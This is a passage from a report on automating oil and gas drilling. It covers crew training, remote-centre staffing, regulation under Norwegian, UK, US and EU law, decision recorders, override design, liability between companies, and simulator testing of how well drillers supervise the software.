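Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues report that the platform was evacuated because of the incident and stayed closed for several months. They kept the details of the technology confidential to protect the interviewees, so outsiders cannot judge how much the crew's trust contributed to the incident compared with the equipment's design. The developers were also recalling events from some time earlier, and their memories may have changed.

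*Organizational change management theories and safety* (Sætren and Laumann, 2017) argues that managers should treat users as experts and encourage "trained scepticism" instead of trying to overcome resistance. A company could do this by asking each driller and the designers, before the first well, to list separately what would make them switch the software off. If a driller's list omits a hazard the designers included, such as a frozen flow meter, the driller needs more training. If the driller lists a hazard the designers missed, the software may need to change.

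### Designing a training programme

On the platform that Sætren studied, drillers and their supervisors took a three-day course on a simulator that resembled the real equipment. The rest of the crew spent two days in a classroom learning how to rig up the equipment. Both courses took place several months before drilling began. A driller later made a mistake by acting as if the rig were drilling conventionally, when the new method sometimes required the opposite action. Training therefore has to change some old habits as well as explain the new controls.

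On Askepott, the crew took courses before the software was finished, and the software later worked differently from what they had learned. Nobody had defined what skill a driller needed or when training was complete. The crew's skills faded during long gaps between uses of the system, and they relied on trainers ashore to help them set it up and use it.

The programme below addresses these weaknesses. Its stages and tests are suggestions, which each company would need to adapt to its own equipment.

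| Stage | What people practise | Who takes part | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Starting and stopping the system, entering limits, reading the display | Drillers, assistant drillers, their supervisors, remote engineers | Does each task without a trainer's help |
| Edges of the limits | Narrow pressure windows, bad sensor readings, automatic shut-offs | Same group | Predicts what the system will do next |
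| Takeover | Failed recoveries, lost connections, partly manual control | Drillers and assistant drillers | Explains the state of the well and takes control before the safe state runs out |
| Team simulation | A kick, conflicting advice, a fault during a shift change | Full shift, remote engineer and operating company's supervisor | Everyone knows who decides and passes on what others need |
| Refreshers | Short versions of the last three stages | Everyone in those stages | Passes again after a long gap, an incident or a major update |

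Crews interviewed by Holen and colleagues asked for simulator practice near the system's limits, where they had little experience. They also reported a lack of team training, possibly because simulators are expensive. One supplier had built a full-scale test facility with the same robots as the rig, where crews could practise taking over by hand. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), a review of research on remote work at sea, recommends training teams to coordinate and build a shared understanding of the situation, as well as training individuals.

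Refresher training has to cover changes to the software. Transocean Enabler received about 300 updates, fixes and improvements between the installation of its automated systems and the audit in October 2021. Retraining everyone for each one would be impractical, but the supplier could mark every update that changes what a driller sees, what a command does or when the system hands over control. Those updates would require a briefing, and another simulator session if they affect how the crew responds to an emergency.

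### Who must be ready before switch-on

Before the system first controls a well, every driller and assistant driller who will work with it should have completed the first three stages, and each shift should have done a team simulation with its remote engineer. The rest of the crew needs a shorter course on which ordinary actions become dangerous while the system is running, such as operating the valve that nearly caused the other crew to lose its well.

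Replacement crew members need the same training but are easy to overlook. The regulator praised Transocean for holding workshops with users early in the design, but people who joined the rig after installation received little practical training, and the company set no system-specific requirements for temporary staff. Holen and colleagues also heard that crew rotations and staffing problems had led companies to send untrained people offshore to use automated systems. Some suppliers' staff claimed that robots made training unnecessary.

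Suppose a rig has three crews that take turns offshore, each with two drillers, and each driller misses 5% of trips through illness or other causes. If absences are independent:

chance that a trip needs at least one replacement = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

A company that trains only its six regular drillers will therefore need a replacement on about one trip in ten. It could train two more people, or agree beforehand to run the system in advisory mode or switch it off when an untrained replacement is at the controls. Either choice costs money, so the company should decide before a replacement has to fly out.

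A shortage of trained people also tires those who are available. On Transocean Enabler, permanent employees had to take over demanding jobs that temporary staff could not do. Drillers could spend three to six hours in the chair without relief, and sometimes a whole shift. The crew also worked to 28 detailed performance measures, timed in minutes and seconds. That pressure gives drillers a reason to postpone breaks and practice sessions.

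SAFE's *Bekymringsmelding vedrørende integrerte operasjoner/ IO-modellen* (2024), a letter of concern from a Norwegian union, reports that drilling staff on Equinor's integrated drilling contracts felt pressure over progress and training, and were given safety-critical tasks they did not feel competent to do. The union has an interest in staffing levels, but its letter draws on a report by the consultancy Safetec that largely confirmed the regulator's observations.

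### One engineer, many rigs

The workload in a remote centre can affect whether a driller receives a warning. On Askepott, some suppliers' programs could not raise an alarm in the drilling software, so the driller learned of the faults those programs detected only if someone in the onshore centre telephoned. If that person was busy with another rig, the call could come late.

Remote workloads could grow quickly. ADNOC estimates that each engineer in its remote centre can now support two to three times as many rigs and that the technology saves 30–40% of engineering effort, according to SLB (2026), which supplied it. ADNOC also describes the oversight as "effective". Some analyses that used to take a day now take minutes with software.

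The two estimates do not match if they cover the same work. If each rig needs 30–40% less effort, an engineer working the same hours can support:

1 ÷ 0.7 to 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rigs

With twice as many rigs, the work would take 1.2 to 1.4 times the original hours, and with three times as many, it would take 1.8 to 2.1 times. Unless the estimates measure different things or other people have taken over some of the work, engineers must be giving each rig less attention than it needs. Neither SLB nor ADNOC's press release, printed in UAE Perspectives' *ADNOC Partners with Houston's SLB to Bring AI to 120+ Drilling Rigs* (2026), gives the number of rigs per engineer or explains how ADNOC judged oversight to be effective.

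ADNOC also reports that the centre cuts incident response times by 4 to 12 hours. Those responses must have taken at least four hours before, so the incidents were probably slow problems such as equipment faults or a deteriorating hole. The figure is encouraging for such problems, but it doesn't show how the centre would perform in a kick, which needs a response within minutes.

### When two rigs need help at once

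Average workload hides the worst moments. Suppose an engineer works a 12-hour shift and each rig needs the engineer's full attention 5% of the time, or 36 minutes a shift. If the rigs' problems are independent, the chance that at least two of *n* rigs need help at any given moment is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

| Rigs per engineer | Average time available per rig | Time per shift when two or more rigs need help | Chance that a rig needing help has a competitor |
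|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 minutes | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 8 | 90 minutes | 41 minutes | 30% |
| 12 | 60 minutes | 85 minutes | 43% |

An engineer with 12 rigs still has more than the 36 minutes that each rig needs on average, so the workload may look acceptable in a weekly report. But going from four rigs to 12 makes clashes more than eight times as common. Better software would help by preventing some problems. If it halved the time each rig needed, an engineer with 12 rigs would face clashes for about 25 minutes a shift, still two and a half times as long as with four rigs and the existing software.

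Real problems are also less independent than this calculation assumes. A storm can affect several offshore rigs at once, and a faulty update can reach all the rigs that use the same program. ADNOC's platform replaced several separate tools, which makes it easier for engineers to follow many rigs. But if the platform fails, they could be left without a clear view of any.

A second engineer who can step in greatly reduces the time rigs spend waiting for help. With 12 rigs and one engineer, at least one rig is waiting for a total of 85 minutes per shift. With a backup, a rig waits only when three or more need help at once, which is about 14 minutes per shift. But the backup must already know the wells, because someone who needs 20 minutes to read the history can do little about a fast-moving problem. One backup could serve several desks, provided they are unlikely to need help at the same time.

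The centre also needs a rule for deciding which rig to help first. Suppose an engineer is helping rig A with rising torque when rig B reports flow with its pumps off. Rig B should have priority because it may have a kick, and its driller should close the well without waiting for the engineer. The driller on rig A should stop drilling ahead and keep the hole clean while the engineer briefs the backup. Without a rule, the engineer might stay with rig A because its call came first.

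Everyone also has to know which decisions the remote engineer may make. Havtil audited remote working at Equinor's Statfjord B platform in November 2023 and found faults in monitoring between sea and land, in responsibilities and authority, and in the management of competence, according to Gulf Oil and Gas' *Equinor* (2024). A team simulation in which two rigs call at the same time would expose confusion about authority more safely than a real emergency.

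The centre should record every request for help, the time until someone with the right knowledge responds, and how long the rig could safely have waited. It can then set its staffing by how long rigs wait rather than by how many fit on an engineer's screen. If a rig can safely wait ten minutes but help sometimes takes fifteen, the engineer has too many rigs, even if the average response takes three.

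## Meeting regulations, keeping records and assigning liability

A company that automates a well may have to convince a regulator that its safeguards, training and staffing are good enough. If the well is damaged or someone is hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. Norway, the UK and the US mostly apply their general rules on well safety to drilling software, while the EU also has a law on AI.

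### Norway's goal-based rules

Havtil's regulations set the level of safety a company must reach and mostly let it choose the method. Separate guidelines recommend standards. Markussen and colleagues explain that a company following a recommended standard can normally assume that it meets the requirement. A company that chooses another method must document that the method is at least as good.

Several requirements apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a single fault must not have unacceptable consequences, and a system must enter or maintain a safe state if part of it fails. If one frozen flow meter could give a false reading to both the drilling software and the barrier that should stop it, the company would have trouble complying with these rules, whatever algorithm the software used.

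Section 9 of the Facilities Regulations covers new technology and has not changed since 2011. Havtil's *§ 9 Qualification and use of new technology and new methods* requires a company to draw up criteria for development, testing and use that represent the conditions in which it will use the technology, and then to show that the technology can meet the safety requirements. Under the guideline, a known product used in a new way is new technology. Software with a good record on Texas shale wells would therefore probably need qualifying again before it controlled pumps on a North Sea well with a narrow pressure window. Vår Energi relied on good experience on other companies' rigs, which is useful evidence only if the conditions were similar.

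The guideline names DNV-RP-A203, DNV's recommended practice for qualifying technology, as one way to do this. According to DNV's *Technology Qualification*, the main steps are to set the requirements, identify what is new, list the ways it could fail, choose tests, collect evidence and compare the results with the requirements. For software that controls the pumps, a requirement might be to stay below the fracture pressure, and the new part might be a learned model of friction. One possible failure is a drifting gauge, so one test would feed the software a drifting signal.

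AI makes the evidence harder to interpret because, as Markussen and colleagues note, some systems give different results when engineers repeat the same test. Suppose a program responds dangerously to the drifting gauge in 1% of runs. If the runs are independent:

chance of passing 20 runs in a row = 0.99²⁰ = 82%

Engineers would need 299 test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%, so a company would learn very little from running the test once.

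Torleif Husebø, who has a key role in Havtil's AI work, says in Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective* that the regulations are well suited to AI but standards still need work. He sees only a small step from software that optimizes drilling to software that is critical to safety. That step is easy to miss because a company can take it just by connecting an advisory program to the pumps.

Goal-based rules don't need rewriting for each new algorithm, but they depend on companies knowing enough to set sensible criteria. In *Designing for human performance is key to ensure AI deployments are safe*, Teigen and Dørum (2024) report that their employer, Havtil, met operating companies in 2023 and found that practices for governing AI models and data were not well established. Several companies assumed that data from other firms was good enough without checking it. Companies without a qualification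 process of their own can use the one in Offshore Norge's *Recommended practice for Qualification of new technology and barrier elements* (2022). The industry association wrote it for plugging old wells but describes the process as suitable for any technology.

### Well control rules in the US and UK

US offshore rules are more specific about data. BSEE's well control regulations, as revised in 2019, require real-time monitoring on wells with a subsea blowout preventer, on floating facilities with a surface preventer, and in high-pressure, high-temperature conditions. The company must record and transmit data on the preventer's controls, the mud system and, if the drill string carries suitable tools, downhole conditions. Qualified people must be able to monitor the data onshore.

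Other BSEE rules require the company to make sure that its employees and its contractors' staff can carry out their well control duties. Everyone on the facility has authority to stop unsafe work, and the company must make clear who has final authority there. These rules support a driller who wants to switch the software off. But a company could transmit all the data that the monitoring rule lists without recording which program chose the pump rate, or why. The BSEE rules also apply only offshore in federal waters. State agencies are mainly responsible for regulating well control on land, where the Nabors and Corva software and Exxon's robotic rigs work.

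The UK's offshore approach is closer to Norway's. Its 1996 regulations on well design and construction require the company responsible for a well to prevent unplanned escapes of fluid, so far as is reasonably practicable, throughout the well's life. The company must provide suitable well control equipment and arrange for independent, competent people to examine the well's design and construction. People carrying out well operations must have adequate information, training and supervision. Before the rig operates, the regulator must also accept its safety case, a document explaining how the rig's owner or manager controls the major hazards.

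Independent examination could be valuable on an automated well because the examiner could ask how engineers calculated the software's pressure limits. But an expert in casing and cement may not be able to judge a friction model learned from data. A company could add a software specialist to the examination and give both the same pressure data, so that neither assumes the other has checked it.

Rules about competence and supervision do not settle whether a person with a dashboard and a stop button is still "in control" when software adjusts the machines every 200 milliseconds. Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues raise this question in *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems* (2026). They find that regulators have not defined how much authority that person needs or how quickly they must be able to act.

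### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says more about what the person needs, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, cover five abilities. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

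- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it

Article 26 adds duties for the company using the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together these duties cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. They address a person's power to act and knowledge of the situation, and the point about automation bias helps with attention. They don't deal directly with intentions, so a supplier and an operating company could fulfil them all and still pay the driller a bonus that discourages switching the software off.

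Under Article 14, the stop function should also bring the system to a halt in a safe state. On a well, that may mean stopping the software while the pumps keep running. A supplier therefore needs to work out the safe state for each operation as well as provide a stop button.

### Whether drilling software is high-risk

Hnatushenko and colleagues write that autonomous drilling systems fall squarely within the Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure, but in their conclusion they also call for the status of drilling AI to be clarified. The Act's wording is much narrower than they suggest. Annex III, point 2, covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of electricity, gas, heating and water. It does not mention drilling or oil.

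The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include natural gas production in the gas category but expressly exclude oil production. A system used in gas production falls within the category only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and an EU member state has designated the company using it as a critical entity. Software that only improves efficiency or reduces cost is outside the category.

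The table applies the draft to a gas well drilled for a designated company. The draft has no drilling example, so these are interpretations.

| AI system | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Chooses bit weight and rotation to drill faster | Not high-risk, because it optimizes performance |
| Warns of a kick and leaves the shut-in to the driller | Unclear |
| Closes the blowout preventer | Probably high-risk, unless an independent backup would prevent the harm |
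| Adjusts the choke to keep the pressure within the window | Probably high-risk if the well depends on it for protection |

The kick detector's classification is unclear because the European Commission's examples conflict. The draft lists the detection of dangerous situations among the safety functions. But the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a program that warns an electricity control room of coming outages, since it is one precaution among several and leaves the action to people. A kick detector also leaves the action to a person, but a missed kick can kill the crew.

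Under the draft, companies should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This rewards them for installing independent barriers, but a backup that relies on the same flow meter as the AI system is a poor reason to treat that system as low-risk.

Another difficulty is that a well under construction does not yet supply gas. A development well on a producing field is reasonably connected to gas production, but the connection is much weaker for an exploration well that may find nothing. The same difficulty applies to geothermal wells under the heating and electricity categories. It is also unclear what happens if the operating company is a designated entity but the drilling contractor, whose crew uses the software, is not.

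Earlier interpretations were broader. Teigen and Dørum expected AI that could affect the safety of personnel or the integrity of an installation to count as high-risk. Markussen and colleagues thought the category would also include systems whose failure could interrupt gas deliveries, and Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* treated upstream operations as critical infrastructure. These interpretations had some basis, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property. That could describe a speed optimizer that sends a dangerous pump command. The draft instead focuses on whether the system's own function is to protect.

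The Commission's guidelines are not law, and the courts could adopt the wider reading. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026. On the current text, though, most software that chooses drilling settings would not be high-risk under Annex III.

A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is already regulated by EU law and needs a third-party safety assessment. Markussen and colleagues mention machinery and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both of which drilling rigs use. This could apply to a pipe-handling robot on a land rig, but the EU's laws on machinery and explosive atmospheres exclude mobile offshore rigs and the equipment installed on them.

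Some of the most important safety software may not count as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so Safe Influx's fixed shut-in sequence would probably fall outside it. Both the Act and Norway's rules on new technology could apply to the same rig, but a company whose software falls outside the Act would still have to prove to Havtil that its equipment works.

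### Postponed dates

High-risk systems listed in Annex III must comply with the EU AI Act from 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus set these dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these fixed dates replace an earlier proposal to make the start depend on when the necessary support was ready. The amendment also changes the EU's Machinery Regulation, so suppliers of drilling robots need to check both laws.

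A company that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Suppliers may therefore have to design their products before they know the easiest way to prove compliance.

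McCann FitzGerald explains that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A significant change could be hard to identify in drilling software. Transocean Enabler received about 300 updates in a few years, and no single update may have changed the design much. To notice when small changes have added up, a company could compare each new version with the one in use on the cut-off date as well as with the previous version.

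Norway is not in the EU, but Markussen and colleagues advise petroleum companies with infrastructure critical to the EU's gas supply to prepare for the Act. A supplier may not know which of its customers are designated, because a designated company can require compliance in the contract without disclosing its status.

### Which standards help with which tasks

No single standard covers an automated well, so a company has to combine general AI standards with older documents on safety and drilling. In 2024, Markussen and colleagues found no standard written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry.

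| Task | Document | Use on an automated well |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify new technology | DNV-RP-A203 | Link each possible failure to a test |
| Assess the AI itself | DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* | Collect evidence on the model, its data and its limits |
| Build safety functions | IEC 61508 for components; IEC 61511 for complete systems in the process industries | Develop and check an automatic shutdown |
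| Protect against attack | IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems | Restrict who and what can send commands |
| Maintain well barriers | NORSOK D-010, on well integrity | Decide which barriers must exist before drilling continues |
| Design drilling equipment | NORSOK D-001, on drilling facilities | Set requirements for the machines that the software controls |
| Control a kick | API RP 59, on operations; API Standard 53, on equipment | Check that the automatic sequence suits the crew's procedure and the preventer |
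| Agree who does what | API Bulletin 97, on well construction interfaces | Reconcile the operating company's and contractor's procedures |
| Prepare people and rigs | IADC's WellSharp training programme and HSE Case Guidelines | Add software failures to well control training and the rig's safety case |

Hnatushenko and colleagues propose amending "API RP 98", which they call a well control document, to cover AI. RP 98 is actually API's guidance on protective equipment for people who clean up oil spills. RP 59 would be a better place for new rules on how crews respond when software is running. They also state that IADC and the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers have begun issuing guidelines on automated drilling, but the two works they cite for this are about healthcare technology. Their proposals deserve consideration, but the paper is a weak source on existing rules.

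The paper is stronger on security. An attacker could falsify a pressure reading and lead the software to choose a dangerous action, much as a faulty gauge could. Hnatushenko and colleagues argue that IEC 62443 is hard to apply to software that learns, because the standard was written for more predictable systems. Separating networks and checking who can send commands should still help, but neither shows whether an authorised update has made the software worse, so the company also needs to test how the software behaves.

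The paper recommends an independent audit of the software's decisions at least every six months. That interval would suit software that rarely changes, but software that updates its model every 100 feet, as H&P's did in a test, could change hundreds of times between audits. The company should therefore also commission an audit when the supplier changes the learning method, the inputs or the limits.

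### A decision recorder

Hnatushenko and colleagues propose a "drillable black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. For each control cycle, perhaps every 200 milliseconds, it would store:

- the measurements that the software used
- the action it chose and up to three that it rejected
- its confidence in each action and its estimate of the risk
- any human override, and how long after the software's action it came

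One proposal is to keep only the last 60 seconds of data, on the grounds that storing every cycle for several weeks would produce petabytes. That minute would be saved permanently if something unusual happened, such as a pressure spike, an override or a fall in the software's confidence.

The storage estimate appears far too high. The paper gives no size for a record, but 10 kilobytes would hold about 1,250 numbers, which is generous for the items listed. At five records a second for 30 days:

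10 kilobytes × 5 × 86,400 seconds × 30 = about 130 gigabytes

That fits on an ordinary memory card. The records would reach one petabyte in 30 days only if each were about 77 megabytes. Raw vibration data takes up more space, but a sensor taking 10,000 two-byte readings a second in each of three directions would add only about 155 gigabytes a month.

The company can therefore keep everything, and it has good reason to. Many drilling problems develop too slowly for a one-minute buffer to capture. In the earlier example of stuck pipe, a recorder triggered by the sticking would save the minute before it but lose the two hours in which the software used an outdated measurement of the mud. The recorder could also fail to trigger. If the software misclassifies a kick as harmless returning mud with high confidence, and the driller trusts it, there is no drop in confidence or override to trigger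 the recording.

Hnatushenko and colleagues also worry that detailed logging could slow down the control system. The records above total only 50 kilobytes a second, and a separate computer could receive copies without making the controller wait. If that computer stopped recording, the driller would get a message, but drilling could continue.

The clocks on all the computers need to agree. If they differ by two seconds, investigators cannot tell which of ten control cycles came before the driller pressed the stop button. The record also needs to be protected from later changes, preferably by storing a copy with someone other than the software supplier.

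Even a complete record would not fully explain a decision. A confidence score of 80% shows how strongly the software preferred an action, but not which measurement led to that preference. Investigators could find out by rerunning the same version of the software on the saved measurements, changing one measurement at a time. The company should therefore archive each version and any random values it used, because without them the rerun may give a different answer.

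Suppliers may object that such records reveal trade secrets. The paper argues that the log contains inputs, outputs and scores but not the model's internal workings, and that regulators should be able to inspect it without exception. The concern is still reasonable, because a month of drilling would produce about 13 million examples that a competitor could use to train an imitation of the model. Giving regulators and accident investigators full access while restricting what competitors can see would address most of it.

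### The half-second override

The same proposal would let a person override the AI at any time and never allow the reverse. Pressing a large red button would disconnect the AI and put the system in a safe state within 500 milliseconds.

The stop button and the switch it operates would have to be on the rig. A command sent through a remote server would always be too slow to meet the target, because the round trip takes five to seven seconds even when the connection works well.

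Half a second is a sensible limit for the electronics, but it makes little difference in most emergencies. A kick flowing at 300 litres a minute puts only 2.5 litres into the well in that time, but another 300 litres if the driller takes a minute longer to recognise it. Meeting the 500-millisecond target would therefore be weak evidence that oversight worked.

Hnatushenko and colleagues suggest keeping the current settings as one safe state. This would be wrong if the current pump rate were fracturing the rock. The rule that the AI can never override a person should not prevent the safe operating envelope from capping a driller's dangerous pump command.

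### Dividing liability between companies

Courts can already divide responsibility for a well accident. In 2014 a US federal judge assigned 67% of the fault for the Macondo blowout to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, without any special law on automation. Hnatushenko and colleagues describe a "liability vacuum" around autonomous drilling, but the harder problem with AI may be proving what caused the accident, which is another reason to keep good records.

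The paper proposes dividing duties as follows:

| Company | Duties |
|---|---|
| Operating company | Set safe limits; provide an emergency stop and a fallback plan |
| AI supplier | Use representative training data; test in simulators; make sure small sensor errors don't cause erratic behaviour |
| Integrator, which connects the AI to the rig | Make handovers clear; detect faulty or false sensor readings |

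This scheme gives the drilling contractor no separate role, although the contractor employs the driller and often owns the rig's control system. A contractor such as Nabors may also supply the software and connect it to the rig. The contract would need to assign each duty to a named company. Otherwise, one company could be on both sides of a dispute while another had no clear duty.

Hnatushenko and colleagues propose basing the presumption of liability on the software's "operational design domain", the documented range of conditions for which it is approved. If an accident happened within that range, the court would initially presume the supplier or integrator liable. If it happened outside the range, the court would initially presume the operating company liable, because the company should have intervened or left the software off. Either side could challenge the presumption with evidence.

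This would give both sides an incentive to define the limits clearly, but nobody knows a well's exact conditions in advance. Suppose the software is approved for pore pressures up to 400 bar. The forecast is 390 bar, so the crew switches the software on. The actual pressure is 405 bar, and the well kicks. The software was outside its approved range, but nobody could have known this from the forecast alone.

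If the forecast had been 390 bar with an uncertainty of 20, the company would have known that 405 was possible. A fairer rule would therefore account for the uncertainty as well as the best estimate, and for whether the software warned the driller when new measurements suggested that the well was leaving the approved range. Without that protection, a supplier could define the range so narrowly that the operating company carried nearly all the risk.

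The contract may change who pays. Drilling contracts often use "knock-for-knock" terms, under which each company covers injuries to its own employees and damage to its own property, regardless of who caused them. A contractor could therefore have to pay for damage to its rig even if another company's software caused it. Hnatushenko and colleagues say that IADC's model contracts are written for a human driller in physical control and have no clauses for autonomous operation. A new clause could state who may switch the software on, who approves updates, who keeps the records and whether the knock-for-knock terms apply to the software supplier.

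The paper also discusses whether the law should treat the software as a product or a service. Someone suing over a defective product may not have to prove negligence, but someone suing over a service usually does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly settles the question by treating software as a product, though only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured driller could use the directive to claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software, but an operating company could not use it to claim for a lost well, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. Companies would still have to rely on contracts, insurance and other laws for most of their own losses.

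### Whether the driller is to blame

None of these arrangements determines whether a driller did anything wrong. In the earlier example, software raises the pump rate and the pressure will reach the fracture limit in ten seconds, but the driller needs fifteen to notice and react. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, the driller is not morally responsible for failing to stop the pressure rise, because even full attention would not have let them react in time.

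The driller could still be responsible for an earlier decision, such as entering the wrong pressure limit or switching the software on after learning that the gauge was faulty. Investigators should judge that decision by what the driller knew at the time, and should also ask why the system accepted the limit or allowed the software to start.

Holding drillers responsible for every accident may keep them alert enough to prevent some errors, but it cannot make them react faster than is humanly possible. It also gives them a reason to hide near misses, which the company needs to know about to correct the software. If a driller had no real chance to intervene, investigators should look at the people who approved the system on the assumption that the driller could.

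People on rigs have reason to worry about blame. After the Macondo blowout, US prosecutors charged BP's two well site leaders with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. One of the men pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other of it. The case concerned how people interpreted a pressure test, not automation, but it shows that individuals can face years of prosecution even when companies bear most of the financial liability.

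An investigation into an automated well should establish what the driller's screen showed, how much time the driller had left to act, whether the controls worked, and whether the driller had the training and authority to use them. The recorder can supply most of the times and commands, but it cannot show whether the driller feared punishment for stopping the job. Investigators therefore also need to ask about bonuses and about what happened to the last person who shut in a well for a false alarm.

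## Testing the crew and the system together

Before the first well, a company can test whether the driller will have a real chance to intervene, the same question investigators can ask after an accident. It can put a crew in charge of a simulated well, let the software run for hours and then introduce a fault without warning. Tests of drilling automation often examine the software without the crew.

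### What software tests leave out

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a common method, engineers connect the real controller to a simulator, so its commands go to simulated pumps instead of a rig. DNV's *HIL testing* explains that testers treat the controller as a black box, which means they need to know its functions and signals but not its code. They can check how it handles failures without endangering anyone. DNV says they can also connect several suppliers' controllers at one site and introduce single faults to see how the combined system behaves.

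NORCE has built a test environment of this kind for drilling. *A Hybrid Test Environment for Verification of Drilling Automation Systems* (Gravdal, Sui and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenLab, a detailed well simulator that has been online since 2017. Developers can run it from a web page, link their own programs to it or connect it to industrial controllers from leading suppliers. The environment is a hybrid because it also provides recorded data from real wells. It can automatically set up a model to match a recorded well, so engineers can compare the simulation with what happened. According to Oil IT Journal, OpenLab came out of a five-year programme costing 50 million Norwegian kroner and is also meant for training.

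Testing oversight requires a well that responds to the driller's actions, which a simulator can provide and recordings cannot. NORCE's simulation environment could supply the well for a crew trial, and the recordings could be used to check its realism. Gravdal and colleagues built the environment to verify software, so a crew trial would also need the driller's cabin, the usual screens and the people who normally call and interrupt the driller.

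Software can pass every test and still be impossible to supervise, for example if it reports a fault correctly on a page that nobody opens. Safe Influx and NOV tested automated well control on a simulator, and Atchison and Dunphy list the objectives as integrating the systems and completing the shut-in. The listed objectives did not include checking whether a driller would notice a failed shut-in.

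Even a test with a person at the controls may not show whether that person would notice a fault. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), a study from outside oil drilling, researchers gave a robot an estimate of a bolt's position that was wrong by about four centimetres. They assumed that the person would miss the error during the check and see it on camera during the next step. The person then took over and finished the job. The test showed that the manual controls worked, but the researchers had decided beforehand when the person would notice the error.

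### Mode confusion

Some faults arise from the interaction between a working system and a competent driller. Iversen and colleagues (2013), in *Drilling Automation: Potential for Human Error*, examined mode confusion, in which a system behaves differently from how its user expects and the user does not realise or understand what it is doing. Their aviation example is a Gripen fighter that crashed on a test flight in the 1980s. The pilot was trying to correct an instability that the plane's computer was already correcting.

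In their drilling example, the crew replaces the mud with a heavier one. The driller relies on an automated pressure control system to keep the flow low enough, but nobody has given it the new mud's properties. With invented figures and a fracture pressure of 450 bar, the system allows 40 bar of friction:

pressure the system calculates: 405 bar from the old mud + 40 = 445 bar

real pressure: 425 bar from the new mud + 40 = 465 bar

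The rock fractures although the controller has followed its settings exactly. A software test with the correct mud weight would not reveal the danger.

Iversen and colleagues studied how the mode and level of automation might affect the driller's performance and risk of error. They mainly used model checking, in which a computer searches the possible states of a model for unwanted ones. They looked for sequences of events that would leave the system in one mode while its user expected another. They simulated their test cases in a virtual environment at IRIS, a research institute that later became part of NORCE.

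According to Havtil's *Automatisering og autonome systemer* (2020), a Norwegian report on automation and human factors, the results indicated a link between the degree of automation and the risk of human error. Holen and colleagues also cite this correlation, but neither account gives error rates. The correlation doesn't establish that each step up in automation makes drilling more dangerous, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no such pattern among nuclear plant operators. Model checking can show that a confusing sequence exists, but a company has to test crews to learn how often they fall into it and how quickly they recover.

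### Where drillers look

Roberts, Flin and Cleland, in *How to recognise a kick*, describe spotting unusual changes in the well as a fundamental part of an offshore driller's job. Several researchers have studied this skill with eye-tracking glasses, which record where a person looks, but their samples are small:

- The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) tested the glasses on experienced drilling professionals in a well control simulator. IOGP's *Assessment of eye tracking technology in well control operations* (2023) judged the method effective. Its experiment had two participants and was meant to explore the method's potential, according to JPT's *Eye tracking technology could lead to safety improvements*.
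- *Simulation-based Training To Enhance Process Safety In Offshore Energy Operations* compared experts with novices as they detected, controlled and circulated out a kick. It reports 14 participants in eight teams of two. Eight such teams have 16 places, so some people presumably served twice.
- *Situational Awareness Measurement In A Simulation-based Training Framework* tested 13 engineering students. It combined eye tracking with knowledge tests, voice recordings and checks on whether they followed the procedure.

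These studies offer useful ways to measure awareness, but they cannot predict how often a working crew would miss a fault in its software.

IOGP later took the eye-tracking glasses to a working rig on land. Lobdell and Khatun (2024), in *Eye-tracking study shows trends in drillers’ task engagement and loads*, report that while drilling ahead, every driller there spent considerable time looking at irrelevant things such as food wrappers, posters and hats. The four drillers observed in simulators had not done this. Some drillers on the rig stared at one spot for 20 to 30 seconds, and every stare longer than ten seconds came in the second half of a 12-hour shift. Lobdell and Khatun suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but they had too little data for firm statistical conclusions.

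Drillers looked more attentive overall in the simulator than on the rig, but they paid less visual attention to automatic drilling, which they watched closely on the rig. A simulator trial could therefore overstate drillers' general concentration and understate how carefully they watch the automation. The company should observe some ordinary shifts on its own rigs and compare them with the trial.

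The controls and alarms in a trial also need to match those in the real cabin. Under high workload, drillers on the rig occasionally made errors by using touchscreens as if they were physical controls. The rig's alert system had no flashing lights or sounds to attract attention. If a trial used better buttons or louder alarms, the crew would respond faster than they could at work.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well drilling crews supervise automation. Havtil outlines scenarios by Mihai and colleagues that a company could turn into test faults, although the scenarios themselves are not experiments.

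### Setting up a trial

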